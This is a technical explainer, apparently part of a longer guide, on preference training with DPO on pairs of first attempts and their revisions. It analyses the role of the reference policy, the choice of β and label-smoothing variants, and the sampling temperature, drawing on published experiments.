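When a checker is available, a program can do part of this sorting by restoring the original wording of one changed passage at a time and rerunning the checker. If the answer still passes, the change wasn't needed to pass and can probably be undone. For other tasks, someone has to read a sample of pairs with the changes highlighted. None of these studies establishes how much unrelated change is too much, so the limit is a matter of judgement.

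Pairs that look fine individually can still all differ in the same way. One way to check is to train a small classifier to pick out the revision in each pair from superficial features alone, such as length, number of headings and opening words, and then test it on pairs it hasn't seen. If it is right about half the time, those features don't identify the revision. If it is right 80% of the time, DPO can use them to lower its loss. The features the classifier relies on most show what to change in the reviser's prompt. For length, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues suggest a reviser designed not to make answers longer.

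## What the reference policy does to the update

The reference policy is usually a copy of the policy from before training, and in that case it has no effect on the first training step. Regrouping the terms of the margin shows why. Let $\Delta_\theta$ be the log-probability of the revision minus that of the first attempt under the policy, and $\Delta_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the same difference under the reference policy. Then

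$$m=\Delta_\theta-\Delta_{\mathrm{ref}},\qquad \text{weight}=\sigma\big(-\beta(\Delta_\theta-\Delta_{\mathrm{ref}})\big)$$

Training can change only $\Delta_\theta$. *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* (2025) describes the other term as a constant offset for each example, which depends entirely on the reference model.

Suppose the reference policy gives a first attempt a log-probability of −120 nats and its revision −160, so $\Delta_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is −40. At the start of training $\Delta_\theta$ is also −40, so the margin is zero and the weight is 0.5. A revision with a log-probability of −400 would start with the same margin and weight. DPO therefore doesn't initially give more weight to the pairs with the least likely revisions.

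An unlikely revision can still cause a larger update, because the weight multiplies a gradient that is larger for unlikely text. The derivative of a token's log-probability with respect to its own raw score is one minus its probability, so training pushes up the score of a token at 1% probability about a hundred times as hard as that of a token at 99%.

The reference policy starts to matter once the policy has moved. The table follows the example pair at β = 0.1 and compares DPO with a loss that omits the reference and has weight $\sigma(-\beta\Delta_\theta)$.

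| $\Delta_\theta$ | Margin | Weight in DPO | Weight without a reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| −40 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.98 |
| −30 | 10 | 0.27 | 0.95 |
| −20 | 20 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| 0 | 40 | 0.02 | 0.50 |

By the third row, DPO has mostly stopped updating on this pair, although the first attempt is still almost 500 million times more likely than the revision. If the reference is a different model from the starting policy, the weights on the pairs already differ at the first step.

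### Where the odds settle

Suppose the revision would win a share $p$ of many comparisons with the first attempt. The average DPO loss over those comparisons is

$$-p\log\sigma(\beta m)-(1-p)\log\sigma(-\beta m)$$

Its derivative with respect to $m$ is $\beta(\sigma(\beta m)-p)$, which is zero when $\sigma(\beta m)=p$. The best margin is therefore $\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. Replacing $m$ with $\Delta_\theta-\Delta_{\mathrm{ref}}$ and exponentiating gives

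$$\frac{\pi^*(y_w\mid x)}{\pi^*(y_l\mid x)}=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

The policy's odds for the revision over the first attempt equal the reference policy's odds multiplied by a factor that depends only on the preference and β. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) prove this for both DPO and RLHF in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*.

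For the example pair, take $p$ = 0.8 and β = 0.1. The odds of the preference are 4 to 1, the logarithm of 4 is 1.39, and dividing by 0.1 gives a margin of 13.9. $\Delta_\theta$ therefore settles at −40 + 13.9, or about −26. Even under a perfectly trained policy, the first attempt would be about 26 nats more likely than the revision, which is a factor of over 200 billion. The two texts would become equally likely only if $p$ were 98.2%. If the revision were only 5 nats less likely than the first attempt under the reference policy, training with the same $p$ and β would make it about 9 nats more likely.

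Taken literally, the labels in revision data mean that $p$ = 1, so the margin has no finite optimum. Chen, Malladi and colleagues warn against treating a single recorded preference as a true preference of 100%. In practice, training stops after a limited number of steps, and some pairs conflict. If a reviser corrects the arithmetic in 80% of pairs and spoils it in the rest, $p$ for correct arithmetic can reasonably be treated as about 0.8. If a cheerful opening appears in every revision, no pairs count against it, so training can keep widening the margin through that opening.

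A few thousand revision pairs contain no information about most of what a model knows, so the trained model has to get that knowledge from the reference policy. This is a reason to keep the optimum's dependence on the reference policy, which Li, Lan and Qi (2025) regard as a defect in *InSPO*. They argue that a trained model should reflect human preferences and not the choice of reference.

Their remedy is to have the model score each answer during training with the other answer in its context. They prove that the ideal policy of this kind doesn't depend on the reference policy, but the loss they train with still contains the reference policy, so the proof doesn't cover it. With revision pairs, the remedy would also bring back the context gap, because the model would practise writing a revision with the first attempt in its context and then have to answer without one.

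### What this implies about new answers

Training can succeed even if the first attempt remains 26 nats ahead of the revision. The model generates a new answer each time it is prompted, and it is very unlikely to sample either text again, since a log-probability of −120 corresponds to about one chance in $10^{52}$. Training has worked if the model now produces better continuations at the points where its answers tend to go wrong.

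Suppose the first attempt contains a wrong number, and at that point the model gives the wrong number a probability of 88% and the right one 12%. This difference accounts for 2 nats of the 40-nat gap between the two texts, and the other 38 come from phrases that the reviser reworded. If 4 of the 13.9 nats of margin come from the number, the probability of the right number rises to 88%, and new answers will usually contain it. The stored revision is still far less likely than the stored first attempt, but only because of its wording. If the whole margin comes from the wording instead, the final odds between the two texts are the same, but the model still usually gets the number wrong.

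The relation also fixes only the ratio between the two probabilities, so it doesn't rule out likelihood displacement.

Chen, Malladi and colleagues used DPO to train Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, on human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness, and followed 1,000 of the training pairs. When the loss on held-out data was lowest, the model had reversed fewer than 10% of the pairs it originally ranked wrongly. Their formula for the loss at which a ranking reverses helps explain why so few changed. For the example pair, the loss would have to fall from 0.69 to 0.018.

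GPT-4 also compared the model's new answers with a baseline at different stages of training. The win rate and the share of pairs ranked correctly rose together early on, but later the win rate fell while the share kept rising. Ranking more of the stored pairs correctly is therefore a poor goal in itself.

Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026) take the opposite view in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*. They call the early fading of the weight "premature satisfaction" and treat it as a fault in DPO. Their method, HyPO, replaces $\Delta_{\mathrm{ref}}$ with zero whenever it is negative, so a pair that the reference policy ranks wrongly keeps a high weight until the policy being trained ranks it correctly. In a run with the same starting model and settings as DPO, HyPO raised the share of held-out pairs ranked correctly from 55.9% to 60.4%, and its answers won 55.9%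 of direct comparisons with DPO's. HyPO therefore improved answer quality, at least on UltraFeedback, where models other than the one being trained wrote both answers in each pair.

HyPO is less clearly suited to revision pairs. $\Delta_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is normally negative for these pairs, so HyPO would drop the reference term on nearly all of them. In the example, $\Delta_\theta$ would settle at +13.9 instead of −26, so the policy would have to move 54 nats, nearly four times as far, and much of that movement would be changes in wording. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge another risk, which is that HyPO strengthens the mistake when a label is wrong and the reference policy correctly favours the other response.

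### Choosing the reference

The reference policy is usually the policy as it stands at the start of training. When that model also wrote the first attempts, every margin starts at zero on text the policy actually produces, and any later change in a log-ratio comes from this training run. This arrangement is the simplest to interpret, and any other choice needs a reason.

#### A model fine-tuned on the revisions

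Many pipelines run SFT on the chosen answers before DPO. The fine-tuned model becomes the starting policy, and whether to also use it as the reference is a separate choice.

Suppose SFT on the revisions shrinks the gap in the example pair from −40 to −15. If the fine-tuned model is also the reference, the margin starts at zero, and with $p$ = 0.8 the revision ends up only about 1 nat behind. If the original model stays as the reference, the margin is already 25 when DPO starts, so the pair's weight is only 0.08 and it has little effect on the update. The optimal margin is still 13.9, so reaching it would even mean undoing some of SFT's gain. The fine-tuned model is usually the better reference.

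SFT may not shrink the gap by much. Chen, Malladi and colleagues fine-tuned several models on the preferred answers alone and found no significant rise in the share of pairs the models ranked correctly. A revision shares most of its text with its first attempt, so SFT on the revision can easily make both more likely.

The most direct test comes from *Dependency-Aware Trajectory Refinement for Efficient Multi-Turn Agent Fine-Tuning* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026), which used records of an AI agent that answers questions about images by running searches. GPT-5.4 marked which earlier steps each step relied on, and a program then edited each record. One version removed dead ends, and others also merged parallel searches, with or without rewriting the merged reasoning. The edited record was the chosen response and the raw record was the rejected one, and both ended with the same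 final answer.

The experiments applied DPO to Qwen3-VL-30B from two kinds of starting checkpoint. In the shared set-up, every run started from the same model, fine-tuned on the raw records. In the matched set-up, each run started from a model fine-tuned on records with the same kind of edit as its preference pairs.

From the shared starting point, average accuracy over four tests ended between 46.1% and 48.9%, compared with 48.4% before DPO. The two set-ups differed most clearly on MMSearch, a test of 171 questions that need both images and searches.

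| Edit to the records | MMSearch accuracy, shared start | MMSearch accuracy, matched start |
|---|---|---|
| Dead ends removed | 54.4% | 62.6% |
| Strict merging | 59.1% | 60.8% |
| Strict merging, rewritten | 53.2% | 59.1% |
| Looser merging | 57.9% | 66.1% |
| Looser merging, rewritten | 60.2% | 63.7% |

The matched start was better in all five cases. With 171 questions, a single score has a standard error of nearly 4 points, so the consistency is stronger evidence than any single row. Neither start was consistently better on two of the other tests, one with questions about recent events and one with very hard questions.

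The contrast was sharper with a cruder edit, in which a model deleted steps it considered unnecessary. Training from the shared start diverged, and the agent's output overflowed its context window. Training on the same pairs from the matched start raised average accuracy from 44.3% to 45.9%. This suggests that some SFT on the revisions is a sensible precaution when they differ greatly from what the policy writes.

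The study can't show how much of this is due to the reference. In DPO, the reference is normally a copy of the starting checkpoint, so the two would have changed together. The loss also included an SFT term on the chosen records, and the rejected records came from an existing dataset, not from the model being trained.

The runs also show DPO exaggerating a small difference. Removing dead ends cut the number of tokens in the affected training records by about 16%. After DPO on those pairs from the shared start, the agent used 77% fewer tokens per question. Part of that drop may come from fewer runs getting stuck in a loop, but every pair also rewarded a shorter record.

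#### A stronger or further-trained model

A reference that differs from the starting policy changes how pairs are weighted from the first step. If the reference is a stronger model that gives the example revision a log-probability only 10 nats below the first attempt's, the margin starts at −30 and the weight at 0.95. If the gap is 70 nats, the weight starts at 0.05 and the pair has little effect on the update. The reference therefore determines which pairs the policy learns from, as well as how far it moves.

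Liu and colleagues tested two stronger references on two 7B models. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, each the best over several values of β.

| Model in training | Before DPO | Itself as reference | Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 as reference | Llama-3-70B-Instruct as reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 7.6 | 16.3 | 20.3 | 15.4 |
| Tulu 2 7B | 8.5 | 10.5 | 7.9 | 11.2 |

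The references scored 20.6 and 34.4, so the stronger one wasn't the better choice for Mistral. Liu and colleagues suggest that the reference has to resemble the model in training. Mistral did best with a reference built on the same base model, and Tulu 2, which is built on Llama 2, did best with a Llama model. That is a plausible reading of four results, but Tulu 2 scored only 0.7 points higher with the Llama reference than with itself as the reference, on about 800 prompts.

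The optimum relation suggests a simpler explanation for Mistral's gain: distillation from the reference model. Mistral's best result came with β = 1, where a preference of 80% adds only 1.4 nats to the reference's log-odds, so the trained policy's odds should be almost the same as the reference's. Mistral's final score was also almost exactly that of its reference. If the aim is to learn from a stronger model, having that model write the revisions is more direct, and the results are easier to inspect.

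*Pre-DPO* (Pan, Shen and colleagues, 2025) gets a different reference without using another model. It trains the policy once, keeps the result as the reference, and then trains the original policy again on the same pairs. The second run gives more weight to pairs that the first run learned well than to pairs it couldn't learn. Across Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 2.5 7B models, this added an average of 2.5 points on AlpacaEval 2.0 and 2.6 on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user prompts.

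Liu and colleagues had tried the same thing with Mistral and found a much smaller gain. Their best second run scored 16.75, against 16.24 for the first, and the other four settings scored lower than the first run. Revision pairs call for further caution because, if the first run mostly learned that revisions are longer, the second gives extra weight to the pairs that most reinforce this.

Training can also use several references at once. The loss discussed in *Intelligently Weighting Multiple Reference Models for Direct Preference Optimization of LLMs* (2025) is a weighted sum of DPO losses, one for each reference. The practitioner then also has to choose the weights.

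#### Renewing the reference

Replacing the reference with the current policy resets every margin to zero and every weight to 0.5, so pairs whose weights had fallen close to zero affect the update again.

If the reference were renewed after each round and every round reached the optimum, each round would multiply the odds by the same factor. In the example pair, $\Delta_\theta$ would go from −40 to −26, then to −12, then to about +2. On fixed pairs, three full rounds have the same optimum as one round with β divided by three. In practice, rounds stop before the optimum, but renewing the reference still weakens the constraint keeping the model close to the original.

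In *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2024) updated the reference model during training in two ways. The soft version blends the policy's weights into the reference after every step, and the hard version copies the whole policy into it at fixed intervals. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a Llama 3 8B base model after SFT scored 18.2 with ordinary DPO, 27.3 with soft updates and 27.7 with hard updates. The DPO score came from an earlier paper, so the comparison isn't fully controlled.

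Their results on Pythia models were less consistent. They compared both versions with ordinary DPO on two tasks and three model sizes, using the same renewal settings throughout. Renewal won more often than it lost in eight of the twelve comparisons, and lost more often in the other four.

Yuan and colleagues have since compared TR-DPO, the DPO variant of the soft and hard method, with ordinary DPO and two alternatives. They trained all the models on UltraFeedback and scored them by length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0.

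| Starting model | DPO | TR-DPO | SimPO | HyPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B after SFT | 22.6 | 24.9 | 27.3 | 32.8 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 35.1 | 36.5 | 38.4 | 38.9 |
| Llama 3 8B after SFT | 24.3 | 31.8 | 30.7 | 34.7 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 40.9 | 46.7 | 46.0 | 49.5 |

TR-DPO beat DPO with all four models, though by only 1.4 points with one of them. HyPO's lead is partly due to its reference, a model already trained with SimPO. Without that reference, HyPO's score in the third row falls from 34.7 to 29.3, below TR-DPO's.

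Renewal seems to have an effect beyond that of lowering β. Gorbatovski and colleagues trained a Pythia model at several values of β, with and without renewal, and had GPT-4 rate its answers. At the same KL divergence from the original model, versions trained with renewal tended to score higher, especially when the divergence was large. They suggest that fading weights make it hard to reverse an early drop in the probability of good answers, and that renewal restores the weights in time. The main support for this hypothesis is a toy problem in which renewal kept probability from shifting to answers outside the data.

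Renewing the reference means that nothing ties the policy to the original model any more. If a judge has approved the same mistake across the dataset, each renewal lets the policy move further towards it. *TPMM-DPO* (2026) makes the more general point that updates can continue in a biased direction once the reference stops being a reliable anchor.

With revision pairs, it is safer to renew the reference policy between rounds, as SPaR did, and to collect new first attempts each time. Faults that the model no longer makes can then drop out of the data, whereas training on fixed pairs continues to penalise them. The renewal interval also has to suit the size of the dataset. One of the settings that Gorbatovski and colleagues recommend for Pythia renews the reference every 512 steps, but an epoch of 5,000 pairs in batches of 128 has only 39 steps, so the reference would not change during a one-epoch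 run.

#### No reference

Leaving out the reference saves memory or computation and makes the loss depend directly on the probabilities the model generates with. The simplest version replaces the margin with $\Delta_\theta$. Liu and colleagues compared it with DPO on Mistral 7B, using the best β for each. Without the reference, the model ranked more held-out pairs correctly (69.7% against 60.5%), but its win rate was lower (12.8 against 16.3) and its answers were twice as long. DPO with a well-chosen β also beat the published score of ORPO, a reference-free method that adds an SFT term, by about 1.6 points.

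SimPO does better than this simple version because it partly replaces the reference by dividing each log-probability by the length of the answer and requiring the chosen answer to lead by a fixed margin. Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, derive the rest of the loss from a form of reinforcement learning that rewards varied output instead of closeness to a reference. The derivation doesn't produce the length correction or the margin, which they describe as practical additions that serve some of the same purpose as the reference.

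With those additions, SimPO beat DPO by 3 to 6 points on all four models in Yuan and colleagues' comparison. SynPO also used SimPO successfully on revised answers. Both results are consistent with those of Liu and colleagues, who removed the reference without adding anything.

SimPO's stability may depend on having a fixed dataset. Çağatan and Akgün tried the same objective in online reinforcement learning, where the model keeps generating new answers and a reward model scores them. At both learning rates they tested, Pythia 2.8B learned to exploit the reward model and ended up no better than before. With a KL penalty towards a reference, it trained stably at ten times the higher of those rates. They ran each configuration only once, and repeated rounds of SimPO on new revision pairs are not quite the same as online reinforcement learning, but the result is some reason to keep a reference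 when planning many rounds.

Dividing by length also has an awkward effect on small edits. If two 200-token answers differ only in one corrected number, and SimPO's β is 10, a value in Yuan and colleagues' search, each nat of difference counts for 10/200, or 0.05, half as much as in DPO at β = 0.1. The revision has to be at least 40 nats more likely than the first attempt before the weight on the pair drops to 0.12, and nearly all of that difference has to come from the corrected number. DPO reaches the same weight after 20 nats. In a 2,000-token answer, SimPO would need 400. This is a good reason to prefer DPO with its reference for long answers with short corrections.

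## Choosing β and the sampling temperature

β and the sampling temperature act at different stages of the work, but both go by the name "temperature". PyTorch's *DPOLoss*, a page of library documentation, describes β as a temperature parameter that typically lies between 0.1 and 0.5.

The name comes from the optimal policy, which multiplies each answer's probability under the reference policy by $\exp(r/\beta)$. Formulas in statistical physics divide energy by temperature in the same way. A high β shrinks the effect of any difference in reward, so the policy stays near the reference. (A high sampling temperature also shrinks differences, but it moves the model towards choosing tokens at random.)

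β divides the reward in the formula for the optimal policy but multiplies the margin in the loss, $-\log\sigma(\beta m)$. The two formulas are consistent. A reward difference of 1.39, equivalent to an 80% preference, gives the optimal policy a margin of 1.39/β, and multiplying that margin by β returns 1.39. β is therefore a temperature in the first formula and an inverse temperature in the second, and *SP^2DPO* (2026) uses both terms for it in a single sentence.

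Under plain gradient descent, the size of the first update is proportional to β, but a higher β means a smaller margin at the optimum. This difference can mislead someone who is setting β. The training library EasyDeL, for example, describes higher values as making training focus more on matching the preferences, which is true of the first update but the opposite of what happens at the optimum.

### The target margin at each β

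The table uses the example pair whose revision starts 40 nats behind its first attempt, with a true preference of 80%.

| β | Target margin | Revision's final lead over the first attempt | Margin at which the weight falls to 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.8 | −37.2 | 4 |
| 0.1 | 13.9 | −26.1 | 20 |
| 0.01 | 139 | +98.6 | 200 |

The revision becomes more likely than the first attempt only if 1.39/β exceeds 40, which requires β below about 0.035. For a lighter edit with a gap of 5 nats, any β below 0.28 is enough.

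Only 2 of the 40 nats came from the wrong number and the rest came from rewording, so the 40-nat total is not a reason to choose β = 0.03. Even at β = 0.5, the target of 2.8 nats would be enough to correct the number if all of it applied to the number. At β = 0.01, the target is so large that the model has to change its wording as well. A higher β can therefore work if the reviser leaves the wording alone.

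### When every label is the same

The table assumes that the first attempt would beat its revision in one comparison out of five. In revision data, the revision is always recorded as the winner, so each pair has $p$ = 1 and no finite target.

Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, work through the simplest case, in which there are two possible answers, the reference policy gives each a probability of 50%, and the first is always preferred. The DPO optimum gives the first answer a probability of 100%, whatever the value of β. They argue that RLHF suffers less from this in practice because its separate reward model usually underfits, and so does not assign the infinite reward difference that a unanimous preference implies.

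Because there is no target to reach, the size of the update depends on β, the learning rate and the number of training steps. To see how these interact, suppose each step of plain gradient descent adds $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)$ nats to the margin $m$, as the gradient formula suggests for a pair trained by itself.

| β | Margin after 1,000 steps | After 10,000 | After 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 11 | 16 | 20 |
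| 0.1 | 22 | 46 | 69 |
| 0.01 | 5 | 44 | 218 |

A smaller β allows a larger margin in the long run, but it also weakens every early update. After 1,000 steps, the model trained with β = 0.01 has changed the least, so lowering β to let the model change more would have had the opposite effect.

Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, found this pattern in real training. He trained a 4B Qwen model by plain gradient descent at a fixed learning rate. With the smallest β, 0.0005, the model barely left the reference policy. At 0.002 the KL divergence reached 0.83 nats per token, and at 0.01 it was back down to 0.54. His explanation supposes that training effectively stops once the gradient with respect to the margin drops below some small value $g$. The margin at that point is

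$$m=\frac{1}{\beta}\log\!\Big(\frac{\beta}{g}-1\Big)$$

which is largest when β is about 4.6 times $g$. Below twice $g$ the model never starts to move.

Most DPO runs use AdamW, which rescales each update by the recent size of the gradients. This hides much of the effect, though Kruzhilov still saw it with AdamW at very small β. In practice, β and the learning rate should be tuned together.

Comparing DPO losses isn't a reliable way to choose β either, because the loss depends only on β times the margin. A margin of 10 at β = 0.1 and a margin of 100 at β = 0.01 both give a loss of 0.31. Kruzhilov trained one model with β = 0.01 and another with β = 0.02 and half the learning rate. Their validation losses were nearly identical, but one had moved about three times as far from the reference policy in KL divergence, and their AlpacaEval win rates differed by about 14 percentage points. Dividing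 the loss by β and subtracting a constant makes losses comparable across values of β. This leaves the optimum unchanged, but under plain gradient descent you have to multiply the learning rate by β to keep the updates the same size.

### Losses with a finite target

Label smoothing restores a finite target by treating each label as wrong with probability $\varepsilon$. The loss becomes a weighted sum of the ordinary loss and the loss with the two answers swapped:

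$$-(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(\beta m)-\varepsilon\log\sigma(-\beta m)$$

This equals the average loss for a preference of $p=1-\varepsilon$, so its minimum is at $\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$. Setting $\varepsilon$ to 0.2 reproduces the targets in the first table. A natural starting value for $\varepsilon$ is the share of wrong labels found in a blind check of the pairs.

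IPO, the loss that Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues propose, replaces the logarithm with a square:

$$\Big(m-\frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2$$

IPO pulls the margin towards 1/(2β) from either side. In the two-answer example, the IPO optimum gives the winner 99.3% at β = 0.1, 62% at β = 1 and 51% at β = 10, so β controls the distance from the reference policy even when the preference is unanimous. The IPO experiments used toy problems with three or four answers and no language model. They show that β has this effect under IPO, but not that IPO trains better models.

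| β | Target with label smoothing at ε = 0.1 | Target with IPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.4 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 22 | 5 |
| 0.01 | 220 | 50 |

A β tuned for DPO doesn't carry over to IPO. Chen, Malladi and colleagues note that IPO reverses the order of two answers only if its target exceeds the reference policy's log-probability gap between them. For a pair with a 40-nat gap, β would have to be below 0.0125.

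The effect of β also depends on the implementation. An older version of Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* states that its IPO loss averages log-probabilities over the tokens of an answer, whereas DPO sums them. At β = 0.1, the target margin is then 5 nats per token, or 1,000 nats for a pair of 200-token answers. A total margin of 13.9 nats for the same pair would need a β of about 7.

The documentation for the `label_smoothing` setting has also changed. The older version connects it with the smoothed loss above, while the current page, Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, describes it as the label-flip probability for a different loss, named "robust". Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, designed that loss so that the effects of random label flips cancel out on average. It did better than label smoothing in their experiments with artificially flipped labels, but it has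 no finite target margin. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.1, the weight on a pair starts at 0.625 and falls towards 0.125 but never reaches zero, so training keeps widening the margin on a revision pair for as long as it runs. Someone who wants to limit the margin should confirm which loss the installed version applies.

A finite target limits the size of the margin, but not which differences between the two responses produce it. A stock greeting in only one of them could account for all 22 nats, and the pair would then stop training the model to make the correction.

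### What the sweeps found

β = 0.1 became the usual default without much testing. Rafailov and colleagues wrote, in a passage that *Direct Preference Optimization in One Minute* quotes, that they "did not meaningfully tune" it.

Liu and colleagues ran one of the early sweeps in 2024, on 64,000 UltraFeedback pairs. The scores are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, and "ranked correctly" is the share of held-out pairs in which the trained model gave the better answer a higher probability than the worse one.

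| β | Mistral 7B score | Ranked correctly | Tulu 2 7B score | Ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 14.03 | 49.5% | 9.38 | 46.2% |
| 0.05 | 13.29 | 51.3% | 9.96 | 48.3% |
| 0.02 | 16.06 | 54.4% | 10.46 | 53.6% |
| 0.01 | 16.25 | 60.5% | 7.86 | 60.5% |
| 0.005 | 12.36 | 70.4% | degenerate | 68.0% |

Both models did best with β well below 0.1, but got worse when it was lowered slightly past their best value. With about 800 prompts, differences of less than about a point mean little, so 0.02 and 0.01 are effectively tied for Mistral. Ranking accuracy kept rising as the answers deteriorated, and at 0.005 Tulu 2 ranked 68% of pairs correctly while producing degenerate text. Liu and colleagues found that a smaller β left more tokens with extreme changes in probability, which they think causes the instability.

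Later results do not agree on a single best β. *Harnessing Negative Signals* (2025), on mathematical reasoning, reports that a lower β could reach a higher peak accuracy, while a higher β made training more stable and often allowed a larger learning rate. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), β = 0.05 worked for most runs, but one 70B model trained with it ended its answers by counting upwards or repeating itself, so the researchers raised β to 0.2 for that run. *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026) found β = 0.2 slightly better than the other values tested on paraphrase detection, where each answer is a label.

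Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) ran the largest of these studies, *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*. They varied β and the learning rate together on five Qwen3 models from 0.6B to 14B parameters, and tested the results on eleven benchmarks. For the 4B model, the best setting would beat the worst in an estimated 84.5% of comparisons, and the worst settings made the model worse than it was before DPO. On their main dataset, β = 0.01 gave the best overall score at every model size, but it was also the lowest value they tried there, so the optimum may be lower.

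The best settings did not transfer well between datasets or model sizes. When Mahadik and colleagues repeated nine of the settings on UltraFeedback, the one that had performed best on the first dataset was the worst for both the 8B and the 14B model. The best setting for the 1.7B model was also the worst of the nine for the 4B model. Choosing the run with the lowest validation loss gave results about halfway between the best and worst settings on average, and for the smallest model it led to the worst setting for chat. They trained each setting with only one random seed, so some of these reversals may be noise, but they are a good reason not to copy β from another paper.

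None of these sweeps used revision pairs. The closest is the one in *Learning from Saturated Data* (2026), where a model trained on pairs it had labelled by judging its own answers. With β at 0.1, it solved 5.06% of problems on the first try. The best run, at β = 5, solved 13.56%, which was still fewer than after SFT. The paper suggests that the labels were noisy and that a higher β, by keeping the model close to its reference policy, reduced how much it learned from the errors. β = 5 was the highest value tested, so the result may mainly show that this model should have learned as little as possible from these pairs.

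This suggests that label quality matters when choosing β for revisions. SPaR and CLAIR both used 0.1. If a checker has confirmed the revisions, values below 0.1 are worth trying. If only the reviser has approved them, the search should also include higher values, though improving the labels would probably help more.

#### Changing β during training

Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024) argue in *β-DPO* that no single β suits a whole dataset. They trained Pythia models on human-labelled pairs of answers similar in quality ("low gap") and on pairs in which a small model's answer replaced the rejected one ("high gap"). For the 1.4B model, raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 cut the win rate on low-gap data from 42% to 33%, but a higher β helped on high-gap data.

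Their method sets β afresh for each batch:

$$\beta_{\text{batch}}=\big[1+\alpha(\bar M-M_0)\big]\beta_0$$

Here $\bar M$ is the batch's average margin multiplied by $\beta_0$, $M_0$ is a running average of the same quantity, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the adjustment. With $\beta_0$ at 0.1 and $\alpha$ at 0.5, a batch whose $\bar M$ is 0.4 above $M_0$ gets a β of 0.12. The method also filters out pairs with unusual margins, since a very low margin may indicate a wrong label. Wu and colleagues tried using the same rule to set β separately for each pair, but this made training unstable. *SP^2DPO* also sets β for each pair, based on the meaning and reliability of the preference.

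Revision pairs resemble both of Wu and colleagues' groups, in that the two texts are close, as in low-gap data, but the rejected answer comes from a model, as in high-gap data. The margin is also a doubtful measure of quality here, since irrelevant changes can widen it too. A fixed β is easier to interpret, and it makes sense to find a good one before varying it.

### Sampling temperature

A model gives every possible next token a raw score $z_i$. The sampling temperature $T$ divides these scores before they become probabilities:

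$$p_i=\frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j\exp(z_j/T)}$$

When the model gives a wrong number a probability of 88% and the right one 12% at $T$ = 1, sampling at $T$ = 0.5 lowers the right number's probability to 1.8%, and sampling at $T$ = 1.5 raises it to 21%. At $T$ = 0, the model always writes the wrong number.

#### First attempts

For ordinary preference data, with two sampled answers per prompt, a low temperature can make the answers too similar to use. *LLM Alignment as Retriever Optimization* (2025) found that a 2B Gemma model learned more as the temperature fell towards 0.9, because the rejected answers became harder to tell from the preferred ones. Below that, the two became indistinguishable and training suffered. The threshold differed between models. *InCo-DPO* (2025) describes a similar trade-off. A higher temperature barely changed the answers' average quality but widened the gap between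 the better and worse answers. It also produced more tokens that the policy would rarely choose.

In a revision pair, the reviser creates the difference between the two answers, so they differ even when the sampling temperature is low. But a low temperature reduces the variety of errors in the dataset, because repeated samples mostly contain the same mistake. A high temperature adds errors that the model would seldom make in use. If users will see answers sampled at 0.3, correcting errors typical of 1.2 is largely wasted effort.

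The deployment temperature is therefore a sensible default, and taking more samples is a safer way to find rare faults than raising the temperature. A fault that appears in a quarter of answers has a 90% chance of appearing at least once in eight independent samples. If the deployment temperature is zero, repeated samples will be nearly identical, so variety has to come from more prompts or a somewhat higher temperature. If the temperature is raised, it is worth checking that the faults also occur at zero.

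#### Revisions

A single revision should usually be sampled at a low temperature, because the model has to make one correction and copy the rest. Sampling several revisions requires some randomness. In *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025), higher temperatures made single answers to reasoning problems less accurate, but some higher-temperature runs overtook standard DPO when the model could make many attempts. Lower temperatures wasted many attempts on repeated solutions, while very high temperatures reduced quality too much for extra attempts to compensate.

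In that experiment, a problem counted as solved if any attempt was right. That measure makes sense when the reviser has a reliable checker, but not when it has only a noisy judge.

#### Scoring

DPO normally computes log-probabilities at $T$ = 1 for both the policy and the reference policy, whatever the sampling temperature, because the derivation of the loss uses those probabilities. Scoring at another temperature would implicitly change β. If two answers differ only in their last token, scoring them at $T$ = 0.5 doubles the margin, which gives the same loss as doubling β. If they differ in more tokens, the margin generally doesn't exactly double.

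Scoring should also ignore any sampling rule that excludes unlikely tokens. Otherwise, any token in a revision that the rule excludes would have a log-probability of minus infinity. The simplest precaution is to recompute all log-probabilities with the training code instead of reusing those from the sampling software.

#### Evaluation

Suppose training raises the right number's probability from 12% to 45%. At $T = 1$, the model now gets the number right 45% of the time, but at $T = 0$ it is still always wrong because a wrong number is still more likely. If training had raised the probability to 55%, accuracy at $T = 0$ would have risen from 0% to 100%. An evaluation should therefore use the temperature that users will get.

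The sampling temperature can change which method looks better. Rafailov and colleagues reported that DPO's summaries beat the reference summaries about 61% of the time at a temperature of zero. PPO, a reinforcement learning method, also did best at zero, with a win rate of about 57%. In *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (2025), DPO again improved as the temperature fell, but PPO got worse, so the gap between them depended on the temperature.

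### A small search for both settings

The sampling temperature comes first because testing it requires no training. β and the learning rate then need a joint search.

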